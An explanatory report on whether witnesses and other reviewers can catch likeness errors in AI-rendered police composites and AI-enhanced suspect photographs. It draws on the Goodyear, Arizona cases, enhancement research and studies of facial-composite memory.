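# Can human review catch errors in AI-generated images used in criminal investigations?

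## How police use AI-generated faces, and what a reviewer can compare them with

A facial composite is a picture of an unknown person's face, made from a witness's memory by an artist or with software. Police use one when they have a witness but no usable photograph of the offender. In 2025, a police department in Arizona began using a generative AI model to turn the artist's finished drawing into an AI-rendered composite, a face that looks like a photograph. A generative AI model is a program that produces new pictures after training on a very large number of existing ones. Other departments have used the same kind of software to clear up blurred photographs of suspects.

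An inaccurate AI-generated face can lead investigators to an innocent person or away from the guilty one. The usual safeguard is to have someone check the image for accuracy before it is released. How much that reviewer can catch depends first on what they have to compare the image with, and in a criminal case they have less than one might expect.

### The Goodyear cases

In April 2025, a man in Goodyear, a suburb of Phoenix, grabbed a 14-year-old girl by the arm as she walked near an elementary school and tried to pull her away, but she escaped. The police were looking for a man in his 50s or 60s, about six feet tall and 200 pounds, with brown hair and blue eyes, according to Forensic Magazine's *Police Use AI to Generate Image of Suspect Based off Witness Statements*. Mike Bonasera, the department's composite artist, drew a sketch and put it through ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to make the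 picture they released. It looked like a photograph of a man with a thick brown moustache, wearing a hoodie, with clear glasses over his forehead.

The department did the same in late November, after a man fired a gun near a street corner in the city. This time the image showed a middle-aged man in a beanie and a hoodie, with a furrowed brow and a slightly open mouth. A police spokesperson told Phoenix New Times (2025) that the department had used the method in only these two cases. At the time, it appeared to be the only police department in the United States doing so.

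The artist still interviews the witness at length and draws the face by hand. ChatGPT then renders the drawing as a lifelike face while the witness is present to ask for changes. In *Goodyear PD uses AI for suspect sketches* (Clark), a television report on the first case, Bonasera says the artist tells the program to make the man older or younger, his eyes "less blue", or his chin "a little wider", until the witness looks at the screen and says that this is the guy. The department then publishes the picture. Both releases carried a notice that the image was AI-generated and "does not depict a real person". The notice is true in that nobody sat for the portrait, but the department published the flyer so that people would recognise the target, the real person whom the image is meant to show.

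The spokesperson told Phoenix New Times that the AI "just sharpens the final product". But Bonasera's own account includes changing the width of a chin, which is more than sharpening, and he told McFarland, in *Goodyear is one of the first police departments to use AI for sketches*, that the tool also lets him adjust age, facial hair and scars on the spot. The published face can therefore differ from the drawing because the witness asked for a change or because the model made one that nobody asked for. Someone who later compares the two images cannot tell which changes the witness requested without a record of those requests.

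The police use AI-generated faces mostly to attract attention. If they post a pencil drawing, Bonasera told The Washington Post, "most people are not going to acknowledge it", as quoted in PetaPixel's *Arizona Police Department Start Releasing AI-Generated Image of Suspects*. He thinks younger residents in particular respond to something that looks like a photo. He also believes that seeing a lifelike face helps witnesses describe the offender more precisely. He says the man in the November picture looks surprised because the witness kept mentioning that expression. The method is also faster, taking minutes instead of hours, although Bonasera draws at most seven composites in a typical year, according to Gizmodo's *Arizona Cops Are Now Using AI-Generated 'Mugshots' to Sketch Crime Suspects*. Before the first release, he had tried the method on old sketches of people already identified, and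 department leaders and the county attorney's office had approved it.

The method seems to have attracted attention. Bonasera told Phoenix New Times that the April picture brought in hundreds of messages, far more than a sketch usually does, and that the volume overwhelmed the detectives. In the week of the release, he had told McFarland of only a few leads. Neither picture had led to an arrest by December 2025, when both cases were still open, and no later report of an arrest has surfaced. The number of messages doesn't show whether the faces were good likenesses, because a bad likeness can also draw many responses. The lack of arrests doesn't show this either, since a good likeness may not reach anyone who knows the man.

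A coincidence shows how easily a published face can resemble someone else. The day before the April release, the department had posted, for fun, AI-generated images of several officers as action figures, including Bonasera. Phoenix New Times printed his next to the image of the suspect and found a notable resemblance. Bonasera laughed, said he was not the suspect, and said he did not see the resemblance.

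The police use the pictures to generate leads, not as grounds for arrest, and witnesses "review and approve every image", according to *Ariz. Police Department Using Artificial Intelligence-Generated Images to Help Catch Suspects* (2025), a summary of the Post's report. Witness approval is therefore the main check Goodyear has described for whether an image resembles the suspect.

### Other kinds of generated face

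The idea of using AI to make police sketches is a little older than the Goodyear cases. In December 2022, two developers, Artur Fortunato and Filipe Reynaud, built a program called Forensic Sketch AI-rtist at a hackathon. It used DALL-E 2, an early image generator from OpenAI, to make "hyper-realistic" portraits from a user's description of the suspect. The developers wanted to save the two or three hours that a drawing usually takes. Xiang (2023), in *Developers Created AI to Generate Police Sketches. Experts Are Horrified*, reported that the program had no users yet and that the developers planned to ask police departments for data to test it on. The researchers Xiang consulted called the idea dangerous because it could worsen racial and gender bias already present in witness descriptions.

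Goodyear's method differs in that it starts with a drawing, which a reviewer can compare with the finished face. Wilkins's *Police Admit They're Using ChatGPT to Generate "Sketches" of Suspects* reports that the department insists its pictures are not "AI fabrications" because they begin as traditional composites. The department has a point, since a drawing shows a specific nose, whereas the words "medium nose" fit many noses. But the finished face may still contain details that were not in the drawing. Older composite software also added ready-made material to faces, but it took that material from a limited set. For example, police in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany, use 6,000 facial templates, according to Bielefeld Police's *Digital phantom images*.

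An AI-enhanced photograph starts from a camera instead of a memory. It is a real but poor photograph to which a generative model has added detail. After the shooting of the political activist Charlie Kirk in Utah in September 2025, the FBI released images of a "person of interest" from a stairwell security camera. Users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to enhance them. Grok produced a different person, as PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter* explains. A sheriff's office in Utah shared one of these pictures, Grok watermark included, as a "much clearer image of the suspect", and later edited the post to say that it appeared to be AI-enhanced. (A sheriff in North Carolina gave up such enhancement altogether after withdrawing an altered image in 2026, Public Radio East's *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence*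 (2026) reports.)

The word "enhance" is misleading here because it suggests that the software brings out detail already in the photograph. *I Turned Jordan Drake Into a Knight Using ChatGPT's New Image Model* (Growcoot, 2026) explains that ChatGPT uses an uploaded photo much as it uses a written prompt, and makes a new picture that draws on it. The police in Leesburg, Virginia, seem to have recognized this problem. In January 2026 they had a grainy image of an armed robber, and they knew from the image and from witnesses that he wore a Baltimore Ravens sweatshirt with a five on it. *Police use AI to highlight clothing of suspect* (Kaplan) reports that they had ChatGPT produce a clearer version to show the sweatshirt and deliberately cropped out the face.

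A third use is identifying the dead. On 8 September 2026 the police of Grosse Ile, Michigan, recovered a man's body from the Detroit River and could not identify him. He was about 50 and a little over five feet three, with short, greying dark hair and tattoos on his back, shoulders and chest. The department did not want to publish photographs of a corpse, so it had AI make a lifelike picture of him with his eyes open. The police chief, Todd Brozek, told the Detroit television station WXYZ that the body showed no signs of decomposition and that AI was used only to open the eyes. Police artists have long done related work by other means. The North Rhine-Westphalia force, for example, offers digital reconstruction of the faces of unknown dead people as well as composites, according to LKA NRW's *Visual search aid*.

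Generated faces can also serve as fillers in a lineup, where a witness sees the suspect among people known to be innocent. A generated filler is not supposed to look like any particular person.

### What makes a face wrong

A likeness error is a difference between the face in the image and the target's real face that could mislead someone trying to recognise the target. A jaw of the wrong shape probably counts, but a misplaced freckle hardly does, because it is unlikely to mislead anyone. The man in the November picture may never have owned that beanie, but the beanie would still not be a likeness error because it is not part of his face.

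Several small errors may be harder to catch than one large one. Nathan Wessler, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, told Phoenix New Times that people will notice an image that is "way off". He worries about an image with "six subtle differences" that together make a big difference and that an ordinary person would struggle to pick out. This is a prediction, not a finding, but such an image would be hard to review because no single feature would look wrong enough for a reviewer to stop the process.

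Who can find an error depends on where it arose. For example, an offender's broad nose could appear narrow in the published image for two reasons. In one case, the witness remembers the nose correctly and the artist draws it broad, but the model renders it too narrow. In the other, the witness wrongly remembers a narrow nose, and the artist and model reproduce it faithfully. The two published faces could be identical, with the same likeness error. A reviewer can make three comparisons, not all of which would give the same result for both faces.

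In a **source check**, the reviewer compares the image with the sketch, description or original photograph it was made from. Anyone who has that material can do this without having seen the offender, including the artist, a supervisor or, later, a defence lawyer. If the sketch has a broad nose and the rendering a narrow one, the reviewer can see the mismatch. But if the witness misremembered the nose and the rendering follows the sketch, even a perfect source check will miss the error.

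A source check can also flag a feature that is correct. Suppose the witness wrongly remembers a narrow nose, the artist draws it, and the model renders it broad. The rendering is closer to the offender than the drawing is, but a careful reviewer will flag the nose and have it changed back to the wrong width. The check is useful for testing whether the rendering matches its source material, but it can't establish whether the face is right.

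A reviewer can check only the details that the source material contains. A pencil drawing has no eye colour, so for the April suspect the reviewer would have to go back to the description, which listed blue eyes but not the shade. In the Grok picture, the errors showed in the clothes. PolitiFact noticed that a design on the man's shirt, a US flag with what looked like an eagle, had become a white patch with random shapes, and that his sunglasses had changed shape. Anyone with the FBI image could have seen these changes on the day. The face is harder to judge this way, because people ask for enhancement when the original lacks detail.

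In a **memory check**, a witness compares the image with the face they remember. Only someone who saw the offender can do this, which in many cases means one person. Goodyear relies on this check, and Bonasera treats it as sufficient. Once the witness says "that's the person in my mind", he told McFarland, "that's all we need". The check could catch a nose that the model made too narrow, because the witness remembers a broad one. It could also catch a nose that the artist drew wrongly and the model copied, which a comparison with the sketch would miss. But if the witness misremembers the nose, an image that faithfully reproduces that mistake will look right to them.

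In an **identity check**, the reviewer compares the image with the target's real face, in person or in a reliable photograph. This check would expose the narrow nose whatever its origin, and it is the only one of the three that measures likeness error directly. Growcoot could make one because he was testing ChatGPT's newer image model on a colleague. He thought the first picture did not look very much like the man and the second looked unnervingly like him. Police can sometimes make this check too. Police1's *Texas police review AI use after edited mugshot draws scrutiny* covers a case in which officers in League City, Texas, used AI to clarify a blurred booking photograph of a woman they had already arrested. In April 2026, the sheriff of Chaffee County, Colorado, had AI make a picture of a missing hunter. He had many real photographs of the man and asked the family's permission before releasing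 the picture. Denver7's *An AI image is being used in the search* reports that the sheriff said he would not use AI in criminal investigations.

Nobody can make this check in the cases for which police commission a composite, because the police do not know who the offender is and have no face to compare with the picture. People who know the offender may well see the flyer, but the police cannot tell in advance which callers those are. If a caller names a man who looks just like the picture, comparing him with it does not confirm that he is the offender, because he came to notice through that resemblance. Until other evidence shows that he is the offender, the resemblance does not show that the picture is accurate.

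Once police arrest someone, a reviewer can compare the image with that person's face, though people can draw the wrong conclusion from the comparison. When the authorities in Utah released the mugshot of the man arrested for the Kirk shooting, some social media users compared it with an altered image and saw a different nose, chin and mouth. They concluded that the police had the wrong man, when the error was in the altered image.

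The Grosse Ile image does not fit neatly into this scheme, which helps the reviewer. The police did not know the man's name, but they had his face. Comparing the image with photographs of the body is therefore a source check and very nearly an identity check. It does not cover his eyes or how his face looked when he was alive and moving it.

### Measuring what a reviewer catches

Two numbers describe how well a reviewer does. The catch rate is the share of wrong images or features that the reviewer flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct ones that the reviewer flags. As an invented example, suppose a reviewer checks 100 rendered faces, 40 of which have the wrong nose. If the reviewer flags 30 of the 40 wrong noses and 15 of the 60 correct ones, the catch rate is 75 per cent and the false alarm rate is 25 per cent.

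Neither the catch rate nor the false-alarm rate is very informative alone. A reviewer who rejects every nose catches every wrong one but is useless, because they also reject every correct one. False alarms also do harm here, because a flagged feature is usually changed, and changing a correct nose makes the face less accurate. The catch rate also depends on whether one counts images or features. If a reviewer spots two of Wessler's six subtle differences, the image counts as caught, but the other four errors may remain in the corrected version.

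Calculating either rate requires the target's real face, to establish which images were wrong. Researchers therefore can't calculate a catch rate from an open case, or from the fact that Goodyear's witnesses approved every image. In an experiment, they can show volunteers a person, keep that person's photograph, and later score the volunteers' judgements of a picture against it. No published experiment appears to have done this for AI-rendered composites. The closest evidence comes from research on older facial composites, tests in which people match photographs of strangers, and studies of AI-enhanced photographs.

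## How a generative model puts errors into a face

An image generator turns random noise into a picture that fits the input. The model must produce every part of the face, so it fills in whatever the input doesn't specify, such as the ears, from patterns in its training pictures. Many of the errors that a reviewer has to find come from these filled-in details.

### From a description or a sketch to a face

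Most of the face generators that researchers have recently tried for police work are diffusion models. During training, software adds noise to a very large number of pictures, and the model learns to predict that noise so it can subtract it. To make a new picture, the model starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time until an image remains.

The input guides every step. If it is a description, another network first converts the words into numbers that the image model can use. If it is a sketch, an extra network can pass on the positions of the lines, so that the eyes and jaw end up roughly where the artist put them. Alternatively, the software can add noise to the sketch and start from that. A setting then controls how far the result may depart from the drawing. *Gen-AI Police Sketches with Stable Diffusion* (Contreras, Fidalgo and colleagues, 2025) describes a student prototype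 at Harvard that uses this second method. A blurred photograph can be used in either way. Nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the model that makes ChatGPT's pictures, so its steps may differ, but the statistical problem is the same.

The finished face is a sample from a probability distribution, p(face | input), which gives the probability of each possible face once the input is fixed. Bayes' rule splits it into two parts:

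p(face | input) ∝ p(input | face) × p(face)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right measures how well a face fits the input, and the second measures how common such a face is among the training pictures. The model does not compute the two terms separately, but separating them here shows where an error can come from. A detailed input rules out most faces, but when the input is vague, the generated face depends mostly on the training pictures.

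The published description of the April suspect in Goodyear gave his age, build, hair colour and eye colour, but not the shape of his ears. A model given only this description would base the ears on its training data. If nine in ten men in the training pictures who fit the description have free-hanging earlobes (an invented figure), about nine in ten of the generated faces will have them too. If the offender has attached earlobes, the generated face will usually show the wrong ones.

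The training pictures also limit what the model can draw. In *CG-GAN*, Zaltron, Zurlo and Risi (2020) built a tool for making facial composites on a generator trained on pictures of celebrities. They point out that if none of the celebrities has a scar, the tool probably won't be able to draw one. In *PULSE*, Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020) enlarged small photographs with a generator whose faces were 73 per cent white, according to an analysis they quote. If a photograph is too poor to show the offender's race, a generator like that will tend to produce a white face.

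Some of what the witness said may never reach the picture. Contreras and colleagues had to cut each description to 77 tokens (words or fragments of words), because the network that processed the text accepted no more. *TeLL-Me what you can't see* (Cavasin, Biasetton and colleagues, 2025) describes a different problem with a prototype that makes new pictures from mugshots. Detailed descriptions of the eyes or nose produced close-ups of those features that lost the person's overall appearance, and mentioning the ears produced side views. The pictures were more faithful when the description gave only sex, age, ethnic group and hair. But the model also had a photograph of the person. With a witness's description alone, leaving out the eyes and nose would remove much of what distinguishes one man of 55 from another.

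### The arithmetic of enlargement

A blurred photograph may contain little information about a face, although it seems a firmer starting point than a description because a camera recorded it. If the face is only 20 pixels wide and 20 pixels high, and software enlarges it eightfold in each direction, the original has 20 × 20 = 400 pixels and the enlargement has 160 × 160 = 25,600. Each original pixel therefore has to constrain 64 pixels in the enlargement.

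If each original pixel is simply the average brightness of the patch it covers, a value of 120 means that the 64 new pixels in that patch must average 120. They could all be 120, which might be plain skin. Or half could be 100 and half 140, which might be the edge of a nostril or a scar, and the dark half could lie on either side. Over the whole face, 25,600 − 400 = 25,200 values remain free. (Colour triples both counts and leaves the ratio as it was.)

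Almost none of those combinations would look like a face, and a model trained on faces rules out the ones that don't. This is a real advantage over older ways of enlarging a picture, but it still leaves many possible faces. Menon and colleagues showed this with PULSE, which searches a generator's output for sharp faces that shrink back to a given small picture. From one small picture, they produced faces of several visibly different people, all of which shrank back to it. Some of their enlargements went from 16 × 16 pixels to 1024 × 1024, which is one original pixel for every 4,096 pixels in the result.

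A source check that shrinks the AI-enhanced photograph and compares it with the original would expose a model that had made little use of the original, but it can't confirm that the face is right. All the PULSE faces would pass this check, although at most one of them can be right.

More information about the person helps. *FASR++*, from *Robust Face Super-Resolution and Recognition Through Multi-Feature Aggregation in Diffusion Models* (2026), combines several poor frames of the same person, which surveillance cameras often capture, and each frame can add measurements. Running a second model on the first one's output adds no new measurements of the person. In *HDRFace* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), one model restores the face, and a second uses both that restoration and the original image as a guide. The results were closer to the true faces on average, presumably because the pair makes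 better use of what both models learned in training. But the extra detail in the first restoration is partly a guess, and the second model uses it as guidance.

### Does enhancement help a search find the right person?

Researchers can test an enhanced face without relying on human judgment by running a facial recognition search. The software converts each face into a list of numbers and ranks the faces in a database by how close their numbers are to those of the search image. If enhancement restored the person's real features, that person should rank higher than with the original image.

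Enhancing an image can also make a face search miss the right person. The Organization of Scientific Area Committees (OSAC), a forensic standards body hosted by the US standards agency NIST, gives an example in NIST's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing*. A search with an original surveillance image returned the right man's mugshot, though with a low score. After a generative tool enlarged and sharpened the image, the search did not return him. The tool had changed the shape of the mouth and added detail and colour around the eyes and mouth. This is a single case, chosen to illustrate a risk, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

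A 2024 experiment measured the average effect of AI restoration on face recognition. Researchers blurred 100 photographs to two different degrees, restored them with four AI tools and had three commercial recognition systems score the results against the sharp originals. Restoration did not significantly improve the scores and sometimes lowered them. However, the blur was artificial, and each restored image was compared with the same photograph it was made from, which would not happen in a criminal case.

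Das, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *CVBL-CCTV-Face Dataset for Real-World Face Enhancement and Recognition in Surveillance*, tested enhancement in conditions closer to those of police work. They filmed people with an ordinary ceiling-mounted security camera, photographed them separately under good conditions, and had software match the two. Without enhancement, the software picked the right person 62.6 per cent of the time. Two of the four enhancement models, used as their makers supplied them, reduced this to 57.7 and 59.5 per cent, and the other two raised it to 64.8 and 64.5 per cent. These averages don't show what happened to individual faces, because a model can correct some matches and spoil others, as in the OSAC example, while leaving the total almost unchanged.

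Further training raised the best result to 70.1 per cent, but this probably overstates what police could expect. Das and colleagues say they used different people for training and testing, yet their count of the training images covers all 223 people in the collection, so the models had probably trained on other pictures of the people in the test. Police could not train a model on pictures of an unknown offender. This training used good photographs that the researchers had artificially degraded. When they trained the models on the real security footage instead, three of the four gave far worse results than no enhancement, and one fell to 3.2 per cent.

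The strongest evidence for enhancement comes from *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition* (Ugail, Alawar and colleagues, 2025), a project supported by the Dubai police. They damaged photographs in seven ways, enhanced them with a diffusion model and compared each with a different photograph of the same person. Recognition rose from 29.1 to 84.5 per cent. They acknowledge that real footage usually suffers from several kinds of damage at once, and that they tested only one recognition system. Their breakdown by type of damage also looks odd, because they report 3,000 people but every percentage in it is a whole multiple of 1/21, which is what a sample of 21 would give. The effect may be real for mild, artificial damage, where much of the face survives, but it would be unwise to expect a similar gain from security camera footage.

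### IdentiFace, a generator built for suspects

Enhancement needs a photograph to work from. *IdentiFace* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines a very poor photograph with a witness's memory. The system is the most thorough attempt so far to generate a suspect's face that a database search can identify.

One source of error, called conditional ambiguity, is that a description fits too many faces. Another is sampling variance. Even with a good input, each run starts from different noise and produces a somewhat different face, so any single run may miss the features that identify the target.

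Their answer to conditional ambiguity is to give the model three inputs at once:

- a surveillance image reduced to 8 × 8 pixels, which shows little more than the general shape and colouring of the face
- a rough sketch with the position, size and shape of the main features
- a structured description covering the face as a whole, hair, eyes, eyebrows, mouth, nose and ears

Because a model can generate different faces from the same description, one system has the witness refine the face in rounds. In each round, the model generates a face, and the software searches a database for the most similar real person and shows that person's face beside it. The witness can then accept the result, keep it and continue editing, or undo the last step. To edit, the witness marks a region such as the nose and describes what should change, and the model regenerates only that region. Showing the witness a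 real person's face in every round is risky because it may influence what the witness remembers.

Liu and colleagues tested the inputs on two collections of photographs, one of celebrities and one from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They counted a search as a match when the target was the first result. The table gives the match rates for faces generated in a single step, without editing.

| Input | Celebrities | Flickr |
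|---|---|---|
| Description only | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Description and 8 × 8 image | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Description and sketch | 53.3% | 44.0% |
| All three (IdentiFace) | 66.4% | 59.2% |

A description alone almost never produced an identifiable face. The comparison is a little unfair because the description-only model, unlike the others, had no extra training on these collections. But the 8 × 8 image hardly helped either, and a restoration model given only that image found the target about 1 per cent of the time. Most of the improvement came with the sketch.

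A program traced these sketches from the target's own photograph, and another program wrote the descriptions from the same photograph. No witness or artist was involved, whereas in Goodyear an artist makes the initial drawing. The sketches were deliberately rough, but the eyes and nose were in the right places because the program had traced the right face. The 66 per cent therefore shows how well the model can use a basically correct sketch, not how often a face drawn from memory would lead to the offender.

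The editing rounds raise a similar difficulty. They increased the match rate from about 66 to 84 per cent on the celebrity photographs and from 70 to 85 per cent on the Flickr photographs. (The Flickr starting figure is higher than the table's because Liu and colleagues scored these faces during generation, not after saving them as files.) A program took the witness's place in these rounds. It applied edits one at a time and undid any that made the face less similar to the target's true face, unless the search still found the target. It stopped once two recognition systems, AdaFace and SFace, had both found the right person.

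The program checked identity after every edit, whereas a real witness could only compare the face with memory and might keep a change that makes it look less like the offender. Liu and colleagues nevertheless say that the program's procedure imitates a cautious but efficient witness.

The measured gain also depends on which face-recognition model is used. AdaFace was used both to decide which edits to undo and to produce the figures above. When measured with SFace, which played no part in undoing edits, the rate on the celebrity photographs rose only from 66 to 73 per cent. Average AdaFace similarity to the true face rose from 0.31 to 0.33, still below the threshold of about 0.385 that Liu and colleagues give for two pictures of the same person. The typical finished face was therefore similar enough to rank the target first in a database that contained them, but not similar enough for the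 software to count the two faces as the same person. If the offender is not in the database, the search will still rank someone else first.

In a smaller trial, Liu and colleagues had eight volunteers try to produce the faces of six targets, with 20 minutes for each attempt. The volunteers had a noisy 24 × 24 image and a simple starting sketch, and they could change the sketch, the description and the region to edit. Twenty of the 24 attempts passed, meaning that at least one of the two recognition systems returned the target first from a database of about 18,000 photographs.

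The trial shows that ordinary people can steer the software towards a face in front of them, but it did not test memory, because the volunteers could see the target's photograph the whole time. The four failures may be more informative. All involved the same two targets, and for each target the search kept returning the same wrong person. Even people who could see the right face could not always correct the error by editing, and in a real case the witness would have seen that wrong person repeatedly.

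### What an edit does to the rest of the face

Earlier prototypes had the same gap between the test and the task. Zaltron and colleagues let users develop faces over several rounds by choosing the best ones and mixing or varying them. Their 13 users also had the target in view throughout. The same generator had made the target faces, so the tool was certain to be able to produce them. When other people used the finished composite to pick the target out of five faces, they succeeded 66 per cent of the time on average, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Contreras and colleagues scored their pictures only on image similarity and agreement with the description, and did not test whether anyone could identify a person from them.

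Zaltron and colleagues also found that editing one facial feature can change others, which matters for any tool that lets users edit a face. In their generator, reducing a man's beard made the whole face more feminine, because having less beard and having feminine features go together in the training pictures. They added locks so that users could keep some features fixed while changing others. The marked regions in IdentiFace serve the same purpose.

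An instruction typed into a chatbot may have no such protection. When Mike Bonasera asks ChatGPT to make a chin "a little wider", the model produces a new picture, and its eyes may not match the ones the witness has already approved. Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026), in *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models*, measured this drift in several commercial models, including GPT-Image-2, a newer OpenAI model than Goodyear had for its 2025 cases. On a scale where 1 means that recognition software encodes two faces identically, the similarity between GPT-Image-2's faces and the real person's fell from about 0.71 at the start to 0.53 after four successive edits.

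Part of that fall may have other causes. The edits included turning the head, adding sunglasses and zooming out, which all make a face harder to recognise even if nothing else changes. Ren and colleagues also work for Phota Labs, which sells a product meant to prevent the drift. Still, that product's scores also fell, from 0.79 to 0.70, and drift is a plausible explanation because each edit takes the previous output as its input and so carries over small errors.

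### Errors that look wrong and errors that look right

Some of these errors are visible in the finished picture. Teeth run together, one ear sits lower than the other, or an earring melts into the neck. Menon and colleagues show a face that PULSE generated with a messy patch of hair to account for two dark pixels in the small original. Anyone can spot faults like these without knowing what the person looks like.

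Other errors produce a realistic face that doesn't match the offender's. For example, the nose may look normal and suit the rest of the face, but the offender's is broader. *HalluGen* (2025), a system that deliberately produces such errors for research, defines them as "visually plausible yet incorrect content". Labelling them in real restorations requires experts, who often disagree. The OSAC document describes distortions ranging from extreme and easily recognised to "subtle and compelling".

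Better generators mostly get rid of visible errors because of how developers train them. Many systems, including several of the face-restoration models above, are trained partly against a second network, which is itself trained to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. This discourages errors that make a picture look fake, such as a melted ear, but not an ordinary nose on the wrong man, because real photographs are full of ordinary noses. Developers can add a separate penalty for changing the person's identity, as Liu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both do, but calculating it requires the true face, which they have only during training.

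There is also a mathematical reason why making a face look realistic increases its error. Suppose a blurred photograph is compatible with noses that average 36 millimetres in width, with a standard deviation of 3. A model that always chose 36 would have an average squared error of 3² = 9. But a face built entirely from averages looks smooth and blurry, as Menon and colleagues explain, because real faces are not average in every detail. To make the face look real, the model has to pick one particular nose from the range. Its pick varies around 36 just as the true width does, and independently of it, so the average squared error doubles to 9 + 9 = 18.

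Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *Looks Too Good To Be True*. They show that perfectly realistic restoration entails at least twice the uncertainty that the damaged image leaves about the true one. The result compares methods working from the same damaged image, so it doesn't mean that every improvement in realism makes a face less accurate. A newer model may extract more from the photograph or have more information to work with. Wang and colleagues, for instance, improved on an earlier method in both realism and closeness to the true face.

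A generated face can nevertheless look more realistic but less like the person it is meant to show, as the comparison figures in the same paper show. One older method, DAEFR, produced faces that were statistically more like real photographs than those of another, CodeFormer, but that resembled the intended people less. Recognition software compares faces by an angle, which is larger when the resemblance is weaker, and it averaged 46 degrees for DAEFR and 38 for CodeFormer. Ren and colleagues likewise found that commercial models could produce excellent pictures that no longer showed quite the same person. The researchers asked only the subjects and people who knew them to choose between pictures, since a stranger might miss the subtle differences.

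A more accurate generator can result in more wrong faces getting past a reviewer. Suppose an old generator gets the nose wrong in 40 of 100 faces, and 20 of those also have a misshapen ear. A reviewer who looks only for visible faults will reject the 20 with misshapen ears and pass the other 20, because their noses look normal. If a new generator gets the nose wrong in only 30 faces but never misshapes an ear, the same reviewer will pass all 30.

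## Whether witnesses can tell that a likeness is wrong

Anyone who never saw the offender can miss an incorrect nose if it looks normal and matches the sketch. The witness is often the only person who could point out the error. Whether they do depends on how well they remember the face and what kind of memory the check relies on.

### Recalling a face and recognising one

Recall means bringing information out of memory, as when a witness tells an artist that the man had a broad nose. Recognition means judging something in front of you, as when the witness decides whether a photograph shows the man. Recognition is usually easier than recall, and fades more slowly.

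Goodyear's method needs recall for the drawing and recognition for approving the rendering. Noticing that something is wrong is mainly recognition, but correcting it takes recall, because the witness has to say, for example, that the chin should be wider. People also tend to recognise faces as wholes, not feature by feature, so a witness may sense that a rendering isn't quite right and be unable to say what to change.

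Checking a rendering is also harder than recognising the offender in a photograph, because a rendering only resembles his face. The witness has to decide whether the resemblance is close enough, usually without having made a composite before.

Witnesses' memory may be a poor standard for judging a likeness. Davis, Thorniley and colleagues (2015), in *Holistic Facial Composite Construction and Subsequent Lineup Identification Accuracy*, showed 41 adults a one-minute video of one of two actors. About an hour later, the adults watched a video lineup that contained the actor and eight fillers. Thirteen picked the actor, 13 picked a filler and 15 picked nobody. The test was demanding because a police officer had chosen the fillers to resemble the actors. Still, each filler presumably differed from the actor in more ways than a rendering with one wrong feature would. About two-thirds of the participants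 failed to pick out the actor's real face after an hour, so many witnesses will probably not notice that a generated face has too narrow a nose.

Witnesses also tend to look at the wrong parts of the face. *A decade of evolving composite techniques* (Frowd, Erickson et al., 2015) explains that people rely heavily on the hair, ears and neck when looking at a stranger, but more on the eyes, brows and mouth when looking at someone they know. A witness may therefore approve a picture that has the right hair but the wrong eyes, and the offender's neighbour may then fail to recognise him from it.

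An experiment with EvoFIT, a British composite program, suggests that witnesses make much more recognisable composites when they don't see the hair and other outer parts of the face until near the end. The witness picks the most similar faces from a screenful, and the software combines them into a new set, over several rounds. The researchers measured the naming rate, the share of attempts in which people who know the target correctly name him from the composite. The rate was 23 per cent when the program blurred the outer parts and 46 per cent when it left them out until near the end. The witnesses presumably chose better eyes and mouths when there was no hair to distract them. An AI rendering normally already includes the hair, or in the November case a beanie, when the witness first sees it.

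### Approved composites that few people could name

No published experiment appears to have measured how often witnesses catch errors in AI-rendered composites. The trials by Liu and colleagues and by Zaltron and colleagues did not test memory, because the volunteers could see the target. Zaltron and colleagues chose this design so that they could distinguish software failures from memory lapses.

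In *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026), people recognised AI-generated faces more accurately than real ones in a memory task. The task tested memory for the generated faces themselves, whereas a witness has to compare a generated face with their memory of a real person's face.

The closest evidence on the memory check therefore comes from older composites. Frowd, Carson and colleagues (2005), in *A forensically valid comparison of facial composite systems*, closely imitated police practice. Each of 50 volunteers spent a minute studying a photograph of a male celebrity they did not recognise. Three or four hours later, they described him in an interview and made a composite with an experienced operator who had not seen the photograph.

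Ten volunteers used each of five techniques. One was a sketch by a police artist. E-FIT and PROfit assemble photographed features on a computer, while Photofit is an older kit of printed features that fit together like a jigsaw. The fifth was an early version of EvoFIT. Another 130 people then tried to name the celebrities from the composites, with these results:

| Technique | Ordinary-looking targets | Distinctive targets | All targets |
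|---|---|---|---|
| E-FIT | 5.0% | 33.1% | 19.0% |
| PROfit | 14.2% | 19.8% | 17.0% |
| Sketch | 3.1% | 15.4% | 9.2% |
| Photofit | 4.6% | 7.7% | 6.2% |
| EvoFIT (early version) | 0.8% | 2.3% | 1.5% |
| Average | 5.5% | 15.7% | 10.6% |

A single composite, of the footballer Michael Owen, considerably raised PROfit's result for ordinary-looking men. Forty-six per cent of people named it, but no more than 12.5 per cent named any other composite of an ordinary-looking man.

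The witnesses decided when each likeness was as good as it could be, so they had in some sense checked all 50 composites against their memory. Yet people who knew the man failed to name him about nine times in ten. A witness's approval does not guarantee that a composite will be recognizable.

A naming rate of 10 per cent doesn't mean that witnesses catch 10 per cent of wrong likenesses, or that 90 per cent of the composites were wrong. Nobody asked these witnesses whether the picture was good enough to publish. They stopped when they could not improve it, and the E-FIT and PROfit operators had warned them that only a general likeness might be possible, so some may have known that the face was wrong.

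The people naming the composites also had a hard task. Frowd and colleagues gave 14 students all 50 composites and asked them to match each one to a photograph of one of the ten celebrities. The students correctly matched roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the E-FITs, PROfits and sketches, and about half of the Photofits and EvoFITs. Guessing would have given 10 per cent. Most of the composites evidently resembled the right man enough for students to pick him from ten photographs, but usually not enough for people to name him.

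### Poor tools and poor memories

A witness who sees an error may be unable to correct it with the tool. In an earlier experiment that Frowd and colleagues review, people named E-FITs made from memory 17 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 49 per cent when the makers could see the target's photograph and, apparently, also knew the person. Photofits did no better with the photograph in view, which suggests that the kit could not produce the right face.

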